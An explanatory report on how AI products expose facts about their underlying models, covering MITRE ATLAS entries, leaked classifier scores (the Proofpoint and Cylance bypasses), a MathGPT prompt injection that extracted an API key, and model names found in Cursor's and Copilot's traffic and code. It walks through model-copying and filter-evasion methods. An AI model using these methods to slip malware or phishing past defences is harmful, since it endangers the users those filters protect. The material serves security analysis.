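# How AI products reveal the hidden models they run on

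## Products built on an undisclosed model, and what their users can reach

Many AI products run on a model made by another company. A firm that sells a writing assistant or a customer-service chatbot will often rent a model, send its users' requests to it, and display the responses under its own brand. The firm may name the model on a help page, give it a new name, or not mention it at all.

The *underlying model* is the AI model that such a product runs on, whether or not the product names it. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the model or sells access to it, and the *deployer* is the organisation that builds a product on the model and offers it to users. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of the GPT models and the deployer of ChatGPT.

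Outsiders have learned a good deal about models they could reach only through a product. They included attackers, security researchers, and a few customers who wanted to know what they were paying for. Much of what they learned depended on what the deployer's software let through, so this section first follows the route a single request takes.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone types a five-word request for a greeting into a writing app. The app sends the text to the deployer's server, where software builds a longer message around it. The software usually adds a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the user does not see, before the user's words. OpenAI defines system prompts as developer instructions that the model should follow whatever the user writes.

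The server also attaches settings and a secret key that identifies the account to bill. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, lists about thirty optional settings and a required *model identifier*, the text string that specifies which model to call (gpt-6.2-astra, for instance). OpenAI also accepts a stable label for each end user, which helps it detect abuse, but it recommends that the deployer first scramble the username or email address, which keeps the provider from learning who the user is.

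Many deployers place a *gateway* between their own software and the provider. A gateway is a program, such as LiteLLM, that passes requests on to one or more providers and handles retries, costs and record-keeping. LiteLLM's configuration file has separate entries for a model's name and its base model, so a deployer can call a model "assistant" throughout its own code while using gpt-6.1-sol. Other settings in the file make LiteLLM send a *log*, a record that software keeps of what it did, of successful and failed calls to outside monitoring tools. Copies of a request may therefore sit in the deployer's log, in the gateway's log and on a monitoring company's servers.

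At the provider's end, software cuts the message into *tokens*, the words and fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. For each token in its vocabulary the model then computes a raw score, called a *logit*, which measures how well that token would serve as the next one. The software converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

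where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Take two candidate tokens with logits of 2 and 1 and ignore the rest. At a temperature of 1 the first has a probability of about 73%. At 0.5 its share rises to 88%, and at 2, the highest value that OpenAI accepts, it falls to 62%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the top-scoring token every time. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

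OpenAI lets the deployer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token before the draw, which at the extremes bans or forces the token. The deployer can also request the log-probabilities of each token in the answer and of up to 20 of the likeliest candidates at each position. These closely track the model's raw scores, because by the formula above, the log-probabilities of two tokens at temperature 1 differ by exactly as much as their logits. Users of the writing app can do neither unless the deployer builds it into the app.

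The answer comes with *metadata*, data that accompany an answer but are not part of it. In OpenAI's sample record, the metadata for a one-line greeting include a request number, a time stamp, the model name, the class of service, and counts of 19 tokens read and 10 written. A separate count covers reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards its answer and which do not appear in the visible text. The count of tokens read includes everything the deployer sent, so a user who typed five words and saw a count of 900 could infer that the deployer had added a long system prompt.

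The *headers*, short labelled lines that precede the content of a web response, carry more metadata. OpenAI's headers list the organisation behind the request, the processing time in milliseconds, the version of the interface, a request number and the account's rate limits. The gateway adds its own. LiteLLM's *Response Headers* documents headers for the number of retries, the number of times the gateway fell back on another deployment, the delay the gateway caused, and the provider's web address. LiteLLM also passes on the provider's original headers, with a prefix that marks their origin. In its example, the label on the processing-time line contains the word "openai".

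All of this arrives at the deployer's server. A carefully built product sends the user only the text of the answer, but a programmer has to arrange that. The server may instead forward the whole record because that was less work, or show the user an error message that quotes the provider's reply. Sometimes the app on the user's device contacts the gateway directly, so the headers reach a machine that the user controls.

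Stripping the metadata also leaves the size and timing of the traffic visible. When an answer streams in pieces, the length of each piece reveals some information even under encryption. OpenAI therefore pads the pieces with random characters by default to even out their sizes, and lets deployers who trust the network turn the padding off to save bandwidth.

### Indirect access in the ATLAS catalogue

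People who use a product built on an undisclosed model have *indirect access* to that model, meaning that they can reach it only through the product and not through the model's own interface. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for this kind of access. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, bases the catalogue on observed attacks and demonstrations by security teams. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks.

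MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service*, entry AML.T0047, dates from May 2021. In the July 2026 release, it describes adversaries who use a product containing AI to gain access to the underlying model. Logs or metadata may then reveal details of the model or its "inferences" (the results it computes), according to the entry. The catalogue covers only adversaries, but a curious customer or an auditor has the same access.

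Two neighbouring entries in the catalogue cover kinds of access that fall outside it. AML.T0040 covers access through the model's *inference API*, the interface that a provider offers to programmers. Someone with that access writes the system prompt, sets the temperature and may ask for log-probabilities. They also know the model's name, because they have to supply it. AML.T0044 covers full access, in which a person knows the model's architecture (the design of its network) and its parameters (the numbers set by training), and can run it offline, unobserved.

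The same product can offer more than one of these kinds of access, depending on what people do with it. MITRE records a 2021 exercise in which Microsoft Research researchers searched the Google Play store for apps with a model stored inside them. They unpacked the apps with a standard tool, which gave them full access to the models, though in compiled form. They found that 54 apps were open to attack. Anyone who only used one of those apps had indirect access to the same model.

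Copying a model (AML.T0024.002) is a use of access, not a level of access. The copier sends the model many queries and trains a second model on the answers to imitate the first. The copy behaves like the original without containing its parameters. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley did this to public machine translation services, including Google Translate and Bing Translator. They trained a model on sentence pairs collected from the services, and its translations nearly matched the originals in quality. They then used it to find inputs that made the real Google and Systran services drop sentences or produce vulgar text.

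MITRE classifies the querying step of that exercise as AML.T0040, although it describes the researchers as using "a public facing application". Going by the wording of the two entries, AML.T0047 would fit at least as well. The catalogue's labels are therefore a rough guide, and it is more useful to check whether a deployer's software sits between the person and the model and controls what passes.

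### Access without exposure

*Exposure* occurs when a product reveals facts about its underlying model or that model's internal results. AML.T0047 mentions access and exposure together, but the cases MITRE files under it often involve access without exposure.

MathGPT was a public web application that answered math questions using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic, so the application had it translate each question into a short Python program, ran the program, and displayed both the code and the answer. In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp suspected from this output that the application ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote. He told it to ignore its instructions and print a greeting instead, and it did. He then asked for code that would list the host computer's environment variables, which are settings that a system makes available to its programs. The list included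 the application's secret key for GPT-3. Another prompt, which asked for an endless computation, froze the application until its server restarted. After Stumpp reported all this, the teams responsible filtered certain prompts and replaced the key.

MathGPT was designed to display an internal result, the code, which was enough for an outsider to work out how the product handled its model's output. The exposed API key would have let Stumpp call GPT-3 directly at the application's expense, though it revealed nothing about how the model worked. MITRE classifies that step separately, as unsecured credentials.

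Tay was a chatbot released by Microsoft on Twitter in March 2016 that learned from its conversations. Users of the forum 4chan sent it abusive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote, until it produced similar language unprompted. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch. MITRE uses AML.T0047 in this case only to record that people could send Tay messages. MITRE's account mentions no leak of scores, model names or settings, and the attack did not need one.

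The fraud against ID.me also involved no recorded disclosure about the model. ID.me checks identities for other organisations by matching a selfie to the photograph on an identity document. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He used stolen identities and forged driving licences that showed him in wigs, and he wore the same wig in the matching selfie. Dozens of claims went through, for at least $3.4 million. He found out that the state's employment department relied on ID.me, and ID.me's website set out the steps of the check, but neither was information about the model. He only needed the model to accept his selfies. In another case under the same entry, two people in China used animated photographs to deceive a Shanghai tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million. That case has no recorded disclosure about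 the model either.

MITRE's catalogue also lists discovery separately from access, under its own heading. *Discover AI Model Outputs*, AML.T0063, covers scores and similar results that the product does not need to show and that its makers did not intend for users. AML.T0014 covers identifying a model's general family, either from documentation or from its responses to carefully chosen inputs. MITRE rates the maturity of indirect access as "Realized", that of discovering outputs as "Demonstrated" and that of discovering the model family as only "Feasible". The last grade looks cautious given the record of the past few years, but the order seems right, since anybody can use a product, while learning about its model takes either a lapse by the deployer or some work.

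The deployer writes the system prompt, which mostly describes the product, so a leaked prompt counts here as exposure only so far as it names the model or reveals its settings. Researchers at the security firm Zenity probed Microsoft's Copilot for M365, an office assistant, and worked out from its responses some of the special markers in the text it handled. This helped them attack the assistant, and they also learned about Microsoft's software around the model.

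### What can leak, and by which channel

AI products reveal four kinds of facts about their hidden models: the model's internal results, its identity and lineage, its architecture and settings, and the inference system that runs it. Each kind tends to come out through a particular channel.

Internal results are the figures and drafts that a model produces before the output the user sees, such as a spam score or the probability of each token. They usually appear in logs and headers, because engineers put scores there to find faults and then leave them in. ProofPoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, and Cylance's antivirus program disclosed its scoring to anyone who turned on detailed logging. Attackers trying to get past a model can use these results to check whether their last change to a file or an email helped.

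Identity means the provider, the model and its version. Lineage means the earlier model, if any, from which the developer trained the current one, and it can stay hidden even when a product names its model. The clearest evidence is a model identifier in network traffic, client software or stored logs, as with Composer 2, the coding model of the editor Cursor. When no identifier is exposed, the answers can still provide evidence, because different models produce different patterns. *Fingerprinting* uses these patterns to infer which model or serving system produced a set of answers. Identifiers are quick to read, but the deployer or the gateway can change them. Patterns in answers are harder to disguise, but they support only a probabilistic conclusion.

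The identity of a model matters to attackers because, according to MITRE's AML.T0040, many products rely on the same few models and so share their weaknesses. In one of MITRE's cases, researchers planning to attack an email assistant first tested malicious prompts on the public interface of its underlying model, which they could do only because they knew which model it was. They then emailed the prompts that worked to the assistant.

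Users seldom see a model's architecture and settings written down, including the network's size, the inputs it takes and the temperature at which it runs. They can learn about these from numerical output, especially log-probabilities, or from the software on their own machines. In 2021, Kaspersky researchers demonstrated the second method on one of the company's own malware detectors. The model ran in the cloud, but the product examined files on the user's computer and sent only a list of their features. By taking the local program apart, the researchers learned which features the model used, including data from file headers and the text strings inside a file. They trained a substitute on the detector's verdicts and altered malware until the substitute classified it as safe. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector, although the researchers had never seen its model.

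The *inference system* is the software and hardware that run a trained model to produce answers. It shows mainly in timing, traffic size and a few metadata fields. OpenAI's response record includes a count of cached tokens, which shows how much of a request the system had kept from earlier ones, and the class of service that handled the request, which may differ from the class the deployer asked for. For some time the record also included a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration behind the model, meant to help developers notice when a change there might alter their results. OpenAI now marks that field as deprecated and omits it from its current sample response.

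## Scores left in logs and message headers

Spam filters and antivirus programs are *classifiers*, models that sort their inputs into categories. Many compute a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. The user needs only the verdict, but in 2019 security researchers found the scores of two commercial products, Proofpoint's email filter and Cylance's antivirus program, and went on to get past both. The Proofpoint case is better evidence of how much a leaked score helps an attacker, because the researchers who studied Cylance also had a copy of its model.

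### What a score adds to a verdict

A hypothetical spam filter starts every email at 500 points, adds or subtracts a fixed weight for certain words, and blocks any email that ends below 300. The weights and the threshold are secret. Someone sends the filter six emails that differ only by a few added words.

| Words added | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | delivered | 500 |
| prize | delivered | 320 |
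| free | delivered | 410 |
| prize, free | blocked | 230 |
| prize, free, meeting | blocked | 270 |
| prize, free, agenda | blocked | 280 |

A sender who sees only the verdicts learns that "prize" and "free" are acceptable separately but not together. Adding "meeting" or "agenda" appears to make no difference, since the email stays blocked. A sender who also sees the scores can subtract one from another to find that "prize" lowers the score by 180 points and "free" by 90, while "meeting" raises it by 40 and "agenda" by 50. The sender can then work out, before sending it, that an email containing all four words would score 320, which the second row shows is enough to pass the filter.

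The difference between a verdict and a score can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict carries at most one bit, and much less if one outcome is rare. If a filter delivers 99 of every 100 emails, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits. A score with 999 possible values can carry almost ten. Suppose the filter has weights for 1,000 words and each weight can take 1,000 values. Working out all the weights takes nearly 10,000 bits, so it takes nearly 10,000 verdicts even with a perfect strategy. With scores, 1,001 emails are enough, one neutral email and one for each word.

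This arithmetic assumes that the filter adds up its weights. In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the other words in the email, so the result of a subtraction may hold only for that email. The observer then needs many scored examples and a way to find the pattern in them, such as training a *copy model* on them, as the Berkeley researchers did with the translation services.

Some mail software puts the entire spam calculation in the message header, so a reader can learn the threshold and what each test contributed without running an experiment. The public mail archive of the IETF (2021), which develops internet standards, includes a message whose header lists a score of −2.098, a threshold of 5, and the points from each of nine tests. A high score there means spam. A test labelled BAYES_00 contributed −1.9 points, a valid signature from the sender's domain contributed −0.1,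 and the nine figures add up exactly to the total.

### Proofpoint's header scores

Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then researchers at Silent Break Security, discovered that Proofpoint's Email Protection product left its model's scores in message headers. They presented an attack based on those scores at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. They later published their code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), along with the scored emails they had used to build a copy of the model.

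According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. There were several kinds of score, so they used correlation to find one that reflected an email's general safety. They chose "mlxlogscore", which was related to the spam and phishing scores. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, and higher values meant safer emails.

That figure became the *label*, the answer that the copy model learned to predict from the text of each email. The copy was a neural network that used a *bag of words*, which records the words in an email but not their order. The researchers then searched the copy, on their own computer, for the words that most affected its predictions. Words associated with good scores included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", and those associated with bad scores included "software", "99" and "unsub". They used this knowledge to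 write malicious emails that scored well with the real filter and got past it.

The word "unsub" counted against an email, as a spammer might have guessed, but "tyson" helped, which hardly anyone would have expected. Such associations come from whatever mail the developer happened to train the filter on, and an outsider is unlikely to find them without many scored examples.

The sender of an email does not normally see the headers that the recipient's filter adds. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter could score the message, add the header and pass the message to the customer's mail server. That server would find no such mailbox and return the message to the sender in a "bounce", with the header still attached. An outsider could therefore collect scores without an account at Proofpoint or any of its customers.

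NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the flaw in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The entry covers versions of Email Protection up to 8 September 2019 and describes both stages of the attack, copying the model and using the copy to write emails that score well. NIST classifies the underlying weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which is an odd label because the problem was that the product disclosed too much.

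Proofpoint accepted that every version of Email Protection was affected but rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The rating allows for a small loss of confidentiality and no other harm. The company gave several reasons for thinking that the attack would seldom work:

- The mlxlogscore was an interim figure inside MLX, one of its spam engines, and the product did not use it directly to block spam.
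- The company updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Scores collected in bulk would be a poor guide to that engine's behaviour.
- MLX looked only for spam, and the product did not rely on it to catch viruses or other malware.

Proofpoint disputes how useful the copy was, but not that the researchers copied the model. Its objection about the interim figure is weak, because the researchers chose mlxlogscore for its relationship to the other scores, so raising it would probably have raised them too. Frequent rule updates would make the copy less accurate only if they also changed how MLX weighed words, and Proofpoint does not say whether they did. Its objection about the newer engine is stronger, because an email written to score well with MLX would still have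 had to pass that engine, which the researchers had not copied. MITRE records that the malicious emails got past the live system but gives no success rate, so the risk to a typical customer remains uncertain.

The attack the researchers carried out still depended on the headers. They had no access to the model or its code, and they used the header scores as labels to train the copy. An attacker can also train a copy on plain verdicts, which carry less information, as Kaspersky researchers did when they attacked their company's own detector. But a filter that quietly diverts spam may give an outside sender no verdict at all. In that situation, the bounced headers increased what the sender learned from nothing to almost ten bits per email.

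Proofpoint recommended that customers have the filter check that each recipient exists, which prevents the bounces. It said they could also turn off the header without making the filter less effective.

### Cylance's log and the model beside it

Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019), by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, explained how to defeat it. The researchers first turned on verbose logging, then had the software scan a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, with one byte changed. The log showed that Cylance had detected the file and given it a score of −852. By testing other files, both harmless and malicious, they found that scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign.

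They found that they could raise the score of almost any malicious file by adding text from a popular video game, without rewriting the malware itself. Mimikatz's score rose from −852 to 999. They then tried this on the Center for Internet Security's ten leading malware samples for May 2019, and all ten evaded detection. In a larger set of 384 malicious files, Cylance classified 340 (88.54%) as benign after the researchers added the text several times.

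Other accounts give lower figures. CERT/CC, a vulnerability centre sponsored by the US government, put the reported success rate at about 85% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It added that Cylance's internal tests had produced 50%. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant for users, because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

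Skylight Cyber called its method a "universal bypass". Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) rejected the term and said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The two companies were partly talking about different things. Skylight Cyber meant that the same simple change worked on almost any malicious program, though it failed on 44 of the 384 files tested. BlackBerry was referring to the rest of the product, which also monitored memory and controlled scripts and devices. Skylight Cyber had run altered malware on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product had stopped it, but the company reported this only for an early group of known malware and hacking tools, not for all 384 files.

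CERT/CC lists three parts to Cylance's fix, none of which concerned the log. Cylance added controls to the parser, which extracts a file's features, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the text Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar methods harder to find. It doubted the patch would do much more, because neural networks in other fields had proved easy to fool and the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to try the same techniques and some others on the updated enterprise product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected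 every variation, but does not give the number of samples. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the enterprise one.

Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight Cyber for publishing before telling the vendor. He thought the method might fail against competing products, which he believed relied less on AI, but CERT/CC thought the same approach would probably recover exploitable features from other security products that used machine learning.

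### How much the log contributed

Besides the log, Skylight Cyber used the product's code, patent filings and public talks, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. Its most valuable source was the model itself, which Cylance had installed on the user's machine with the rest of the software. The model was encrypted, but the researchers found the key in the code. They could also get scores without the key, by writing a small program that passed files directly to Cylance's own scoring component. For the altered Mimikatz, this program returned −0.852764, which matched the −852 in the log.

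After that, the researchers no longer needed the log, which had given them one score per file. They could score any file themselves, to more decimal places, and follow the calculation as it ran. They saw that the software reduced each file to 7,000 features and passed these through three matrices, which produced 256 values, then another 256, and finally one score. Matrices of those sizes contain about 1.86 million weights.

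The researchers also got the idea that made the attack work from the model. Alongside the neural network, Cylance had included a short list of program families for which a second mechanism could override the network's decision. One entry was the name of an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had once had trouble with this game and had later retrained the network to treat it as safe, which might have biased the network towards the game's text. They bought the game and tested the guess. Later they used the model's data to discard the text that had no effect, which reduced the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes.

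MITRE gives the log a larger role in the case than Skylight Cyber does. According to MITRE, verbose logging exposed how the model worked, including how it combined several models, and the researchers used this scoring information to work out which attributes helped or harmed a file. MITRE attributes the bypass to the second mechanism overriding the first. According to Skylight Cyber, the researchers learned about the combination of models from public material and the code. They considered disguising malware as one of the listed programs to trigger the override, but dropped the idea because it would have meant matching thousands of features. The text they added acted on the main network instead. Since Skylight Cyber did the work, its account is preferable, and it makes Cylance a weaker example of a damaging log than MITRE's summary suggests.

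The log did help the researchers. At the start, they learned from it that the product used a numerical score and what the scale was, and they later used it to confirm that their own program was measuring the same thing. They might also have succeeded with the log alone. Like the sender in the spam example, they could have scanned a file, read its score, altered the file and scanned it again, trying text from one harmless program after another until the score rose. That would have taken longer, and without the list of exceptions they would have had no particular reason to begin with a game. Skylight Cyber had no need to try this, so the case doesn't show how much an attacker could have achieved with the log alone.

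Cylance would have achieved little by removing the score from the log while the model remained on the customer's machine. The researchers had no access to Proofpoint's model, so the header was much more useful to them.

### Scores in more recent products

MITRE added the entry for this kind of disclosure, AML.T0063, to its ATLAS catalogue in March 2025, more than five years after both attacks. According to the entry, such outputs may appear in API responses as well as in logs. PromptRiskDB, a separate website that presents ATLAS entries with their cases, lists only Proofpoint and Cylance under this one. That count is a poor measure of how often scores leak, because the catalogue depends on people publishing what they find, and vendors have no way to notice when someone reads a score in a header or a local log.

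The definition is also hard to apply because it covers only outputs "not intended for use by the end user", and a product may have several kinds of user. Proofpoint said that customers used its header to see scoring results in other services that handled the mail later. The scores were therefore meant for the customer's administrators, and the harm came when they reached the sender.

Mail services still routinely put scan results in headers. Microsoft scans all incoming mail for Microsoft 365 organisations and records the results in three header fields. One field includes a "bulk complaint level", which is higher for bulk mail that is more likely to draw complaints. The same field also contains values that only Microsoft's anti-spam team uses, for diagnosis. These diagnostic values come closer to what AML.T0063 describes, although an outsider would first have to work out what they mean. Broadcom's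 *Understanding email headers in Email Security.cloud* describes a header with a similar purpose, which helps analysts investigate misclassified mail, but its scan results are encrypted.

Customers have good reason to want this information, because it can help explain why a system ignores an email. In 2026 SimonSimon, a user of the business software ServiceNow, asked on the company's forum why the system had started ignoring emails it used to process. A header showed that the system had flagged them as spam, and the user suspected that the emails' spam score had gone up.

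A fault that Cisco corrected in 2026 shows how an interface can reveal a confidence value by mistake. Cisco's email-security product grades its verdicts by confidence. According to Cisco's *Product Updates*, some searches and counts in the product's public programming interface included medium-confidence verdicts when they should have covered only high-confidence ones. This was much less serious than the Proofpoint leak. Even if customers could tell the two grades apart, they would learn at most one extra bit per verdict, and Cisco's notes describe the problem as incorrect search results, with no mention of an attack.

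## Model names in network traffic, client software and stored logs

A product that calls a rented model has to name it so that the provider's server runs the right one. The name then also appears in responses, error messages, bills and monitoring records, where a user may come across it. In March 2026 a developer found the name of another company's model in the traffic of Cursor, an AI code editor, less than a day after Cursor had launched the model as its own.

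### How a name spreads

Requests and responses in OpenAI's API both have a "model" field, and the two values can differ. A request for gpt-4o, for example, could return the dated name gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which identifies the model more exactly. The deprecated "system_fingerprint" field did not identify the model.

Many other providers and hosting companies copy OpenAI's format, including the "model" field, so that deployers can switch to them easily. Anyone who inspects the traffic of an unfamiliar product therefore knows to look for that field.

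Error messages can also reveal a model's name. If a deployer requests a model that does not exist, or that its account may not use, OpenAI's error message repeats the name. A product that passes such errors straight to its users may therefore first reveal its model's name when the provider retires that model.

Monitoring tools keep the model's name for longer. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that define one attribute for the model requested (gen_ai.request.model) and another for the model that answered (gen_ai.response.model). For a customised model, the second attribute should be more specific than the name of the original model. The conventions also recommend putting the requested model's name in the title of each recorded call. By default, the tools leave out prompts and answers, which may be sensitive, but include the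 model's name, so a company that is careful with its customers' text may still hold a complete record of which models it used and when.

Engineers record which model handled each request because models differ in price and speed. If costs double on a certain day, an engineer will first check whether the model changed. For the same reason, engineers tend to choose names that describe where a model came from and how it differs from the last one, so the names also reveal these details to outsiders who see them.

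### The string in Cursor's traffic

Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The technology news site VentureBeat found no sign in the launch material that the model was available outside the editor, so users had only indirect access to it. Cursor credited the model's improvement over earlier versions to its first run of *continued pretraining*, further training of an existing model on a large body of text, in this case mostly code. The term implied that Composer 2 was built on an existing model, but the announcement did not name one.

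A developer known as Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn set up a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and lets its owner read it, and sent Cursor's traffic through it. One outgoing request contained this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Fynn posted it on X, concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", and advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. RL is *reinforcement learning*, in which software adjusts a model according to how well it performs tasks. Fynn added that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and that the missing block in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon blocked the interception again.

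Accounts differ on where the identifier appeared. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* (Yan, 2026) places it in a response, while VentureBeat places it in a request, which is more likely. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user who linked to Fynn's post described the evidence as a model name in "the base OpenAI URL". Cursor has a setting that replaces OpenAI's address with one the user chooses. If the user enters a proxy's address, Cursor's requests go to the proxy, according to the bug report *Requests are sent to incorrect endpoint when using base URL override*. The setting could also redirect requests not meant for OpenAI. In *Cursor is using OpenAI base url for Gemini calls*, a user complained that calls to Google's Gemini were going to the substitute address and costing the user money there. If Cursor treated calls to Composer 2 the same way, Fynn's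 proxy would have received the identifier in the request, before any server answered.

A model name in a request is more reliable than one in a response. Cursor's product would have failed if its requests had contained a name that the host did not recognise, whereas a deployer or gateway can change the name in a response without breaking anything.

Some parts of the string now have public confirmation, and others are still guesses.

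| Part | Likely meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere/models | a model in Anysphere's account with a hosting company | Fireworks AI, the host that Moonshot later named, uses this format |
| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Cursor and Moonshot both confirmed the base |
| rl | reinforcement learning | Cursor has described this stage in detail |
| 0317 | 17 March | a guess |
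| s515 | training step 515 | a guess |
| fast | the faster of two variants | Cursor offered a variant with this name |

*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) suggests reading 0317 as a date and s515 as a training step, but presents these only as resemblances. 17 March would be two days before the launch, which is late but possible for the last saved version of a model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives some indirect support for the reading of s515. During reinforcement learning, Cursor sent updated parameters to its inference servers after every training step and could test the model from a chosen step, so engineers would have needed a way to label the steps. But "s" could as easily stand for "seed", the number that starts a random process.

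Fynn's summary was slightly wrong because nothing in the identifier indicated that continued pretraining came before the reinforcement learning.

### Admissions, authorisation and the licence

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours. By Yan's account, Robinson first wrote only that Composer 2 had started from "an open-source base" and named Kimi in a later post. Robinson also said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into the model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was a mistake not to mention Kimi at the start. Later that month, Rush named the base in *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanked the team behind it.

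Moonshot's reaction was less consistent. Its head of pretraining, Yulun Du, reported that Composer 2 and Kimi had identical tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and publicly asked a Cursor co-founder about the licence and payment. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reports that Du later deleted the posts. Two other employees also posted and then deleted their posts. Yan reports that they confirmed the link between the models, while *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reports that they confirmed Cursor lacked authorisation.

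On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and wrote that it used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post. Fireworks AI is an American company that hosts models and provides systems for training and running them. Cursor's technical report describes a partnership with Fireworks to run the model during reinforcement learning, which supports part of Moonshot's statement.

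The licence question arose because Moonshot adds a condition to the permissive MIT licence it uses for Kimi K2.5. The condition, as the forum user quoted it, applies to commercial products that use the model or a derivative of it and have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in their user interface.

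Cursor's annual revenue was about $2 billion, according to an estimate in *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*. That is roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's threshold. The interface showed the name Composer 2 and did not mention Kimi. If Cursor's only right to use the model came from the public licence, Cursor very probably breached it.

Robinson answered that Cursor complied through its terms with Fireworks. This defence is reasonable in principle, because the owner of a work can offer it to the public on one set of conditions and to a particular customer on another. Moonshot, which the clause protects, called the arrangement authorised, but did not explain in its statement what the partnership covered, when it began, or whether Fireworks had the right to waive the display requirement for its customers. VentureBeat reported that Cursor's use "was commercially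 licensed", but also that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement. Both could be true if the agreement covered access to the model but not the display of its name.

Yan argues that the clause will become "decorative" if Moonshot does not enforce it against a company as large as Cursor. That would follow if Moonshot had let a breach pass. But if Cursor or Fireworks paid for different terms, the clause worked much as many such clauses do, by giving a large user a reason to negotiate.

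*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) describes a stricter licence for Moonshot's next major model, released in July 2026. A "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve consecutive months. Hosting companies such as Fireworks seem to be the most likely target. The older clause applied only above $20 million in revenue a month, and it only required companies to display the model's name.

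In October 2025, before the leak, someone asked Sasha Rush, Cursor's head of research, whether the first Composer was a modified open model. Rush spoke about reinforcement learning instead, and Willison described the replies as evasive. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reported in March 2026 that Composer 1.5 used the same base as the first version. Cursor had still not disclosed that base, and named one only for the model whose identifier had leaked.

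Cursor then changed its practice. In May 2026 its *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that the new version used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved copy, as Composer 2, and the company's product page repeats this. When SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, the two were already training a much larger model from scratch, so Cursor may soon have no outside base model to disclose. By 2 December SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

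### Names in client code, browser data and an open database

Fynn had to intercept a request. Others have found model names in software on their own machines, in data a server had already sent them, and, in one case, in a database its owner had left open to anyone.

The oldest of these cases concerns GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that first ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. In 2022 Parth Thakkar took apart Copilot's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Developers usually compress such extensions into a single file and shorten variable names, which makes the code hard to read, but they have to leave the model's name as it is because the server would not recognise a shortened one. Thakkar found the name "cushman-ml". OpenAI then offered a Codex model called code-cushman-001, so Thakkar inferred that Copilot's model had about 12 billion parameters rather than 175 billion,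 the size of GPT-3. The inference was sensible but assumed that GitHub and OpenAI used "cushman" for models of the same size. GitHub has since changed Copilot's models many times and now lets users choose among several.

In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o examined the data that the server sent to their browsers, which included a model name for each answer. For some emotional or sensitive messages, the name was "gpt-5-chat-safety" instead of GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that sent such messages to other models, one message at a time, and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

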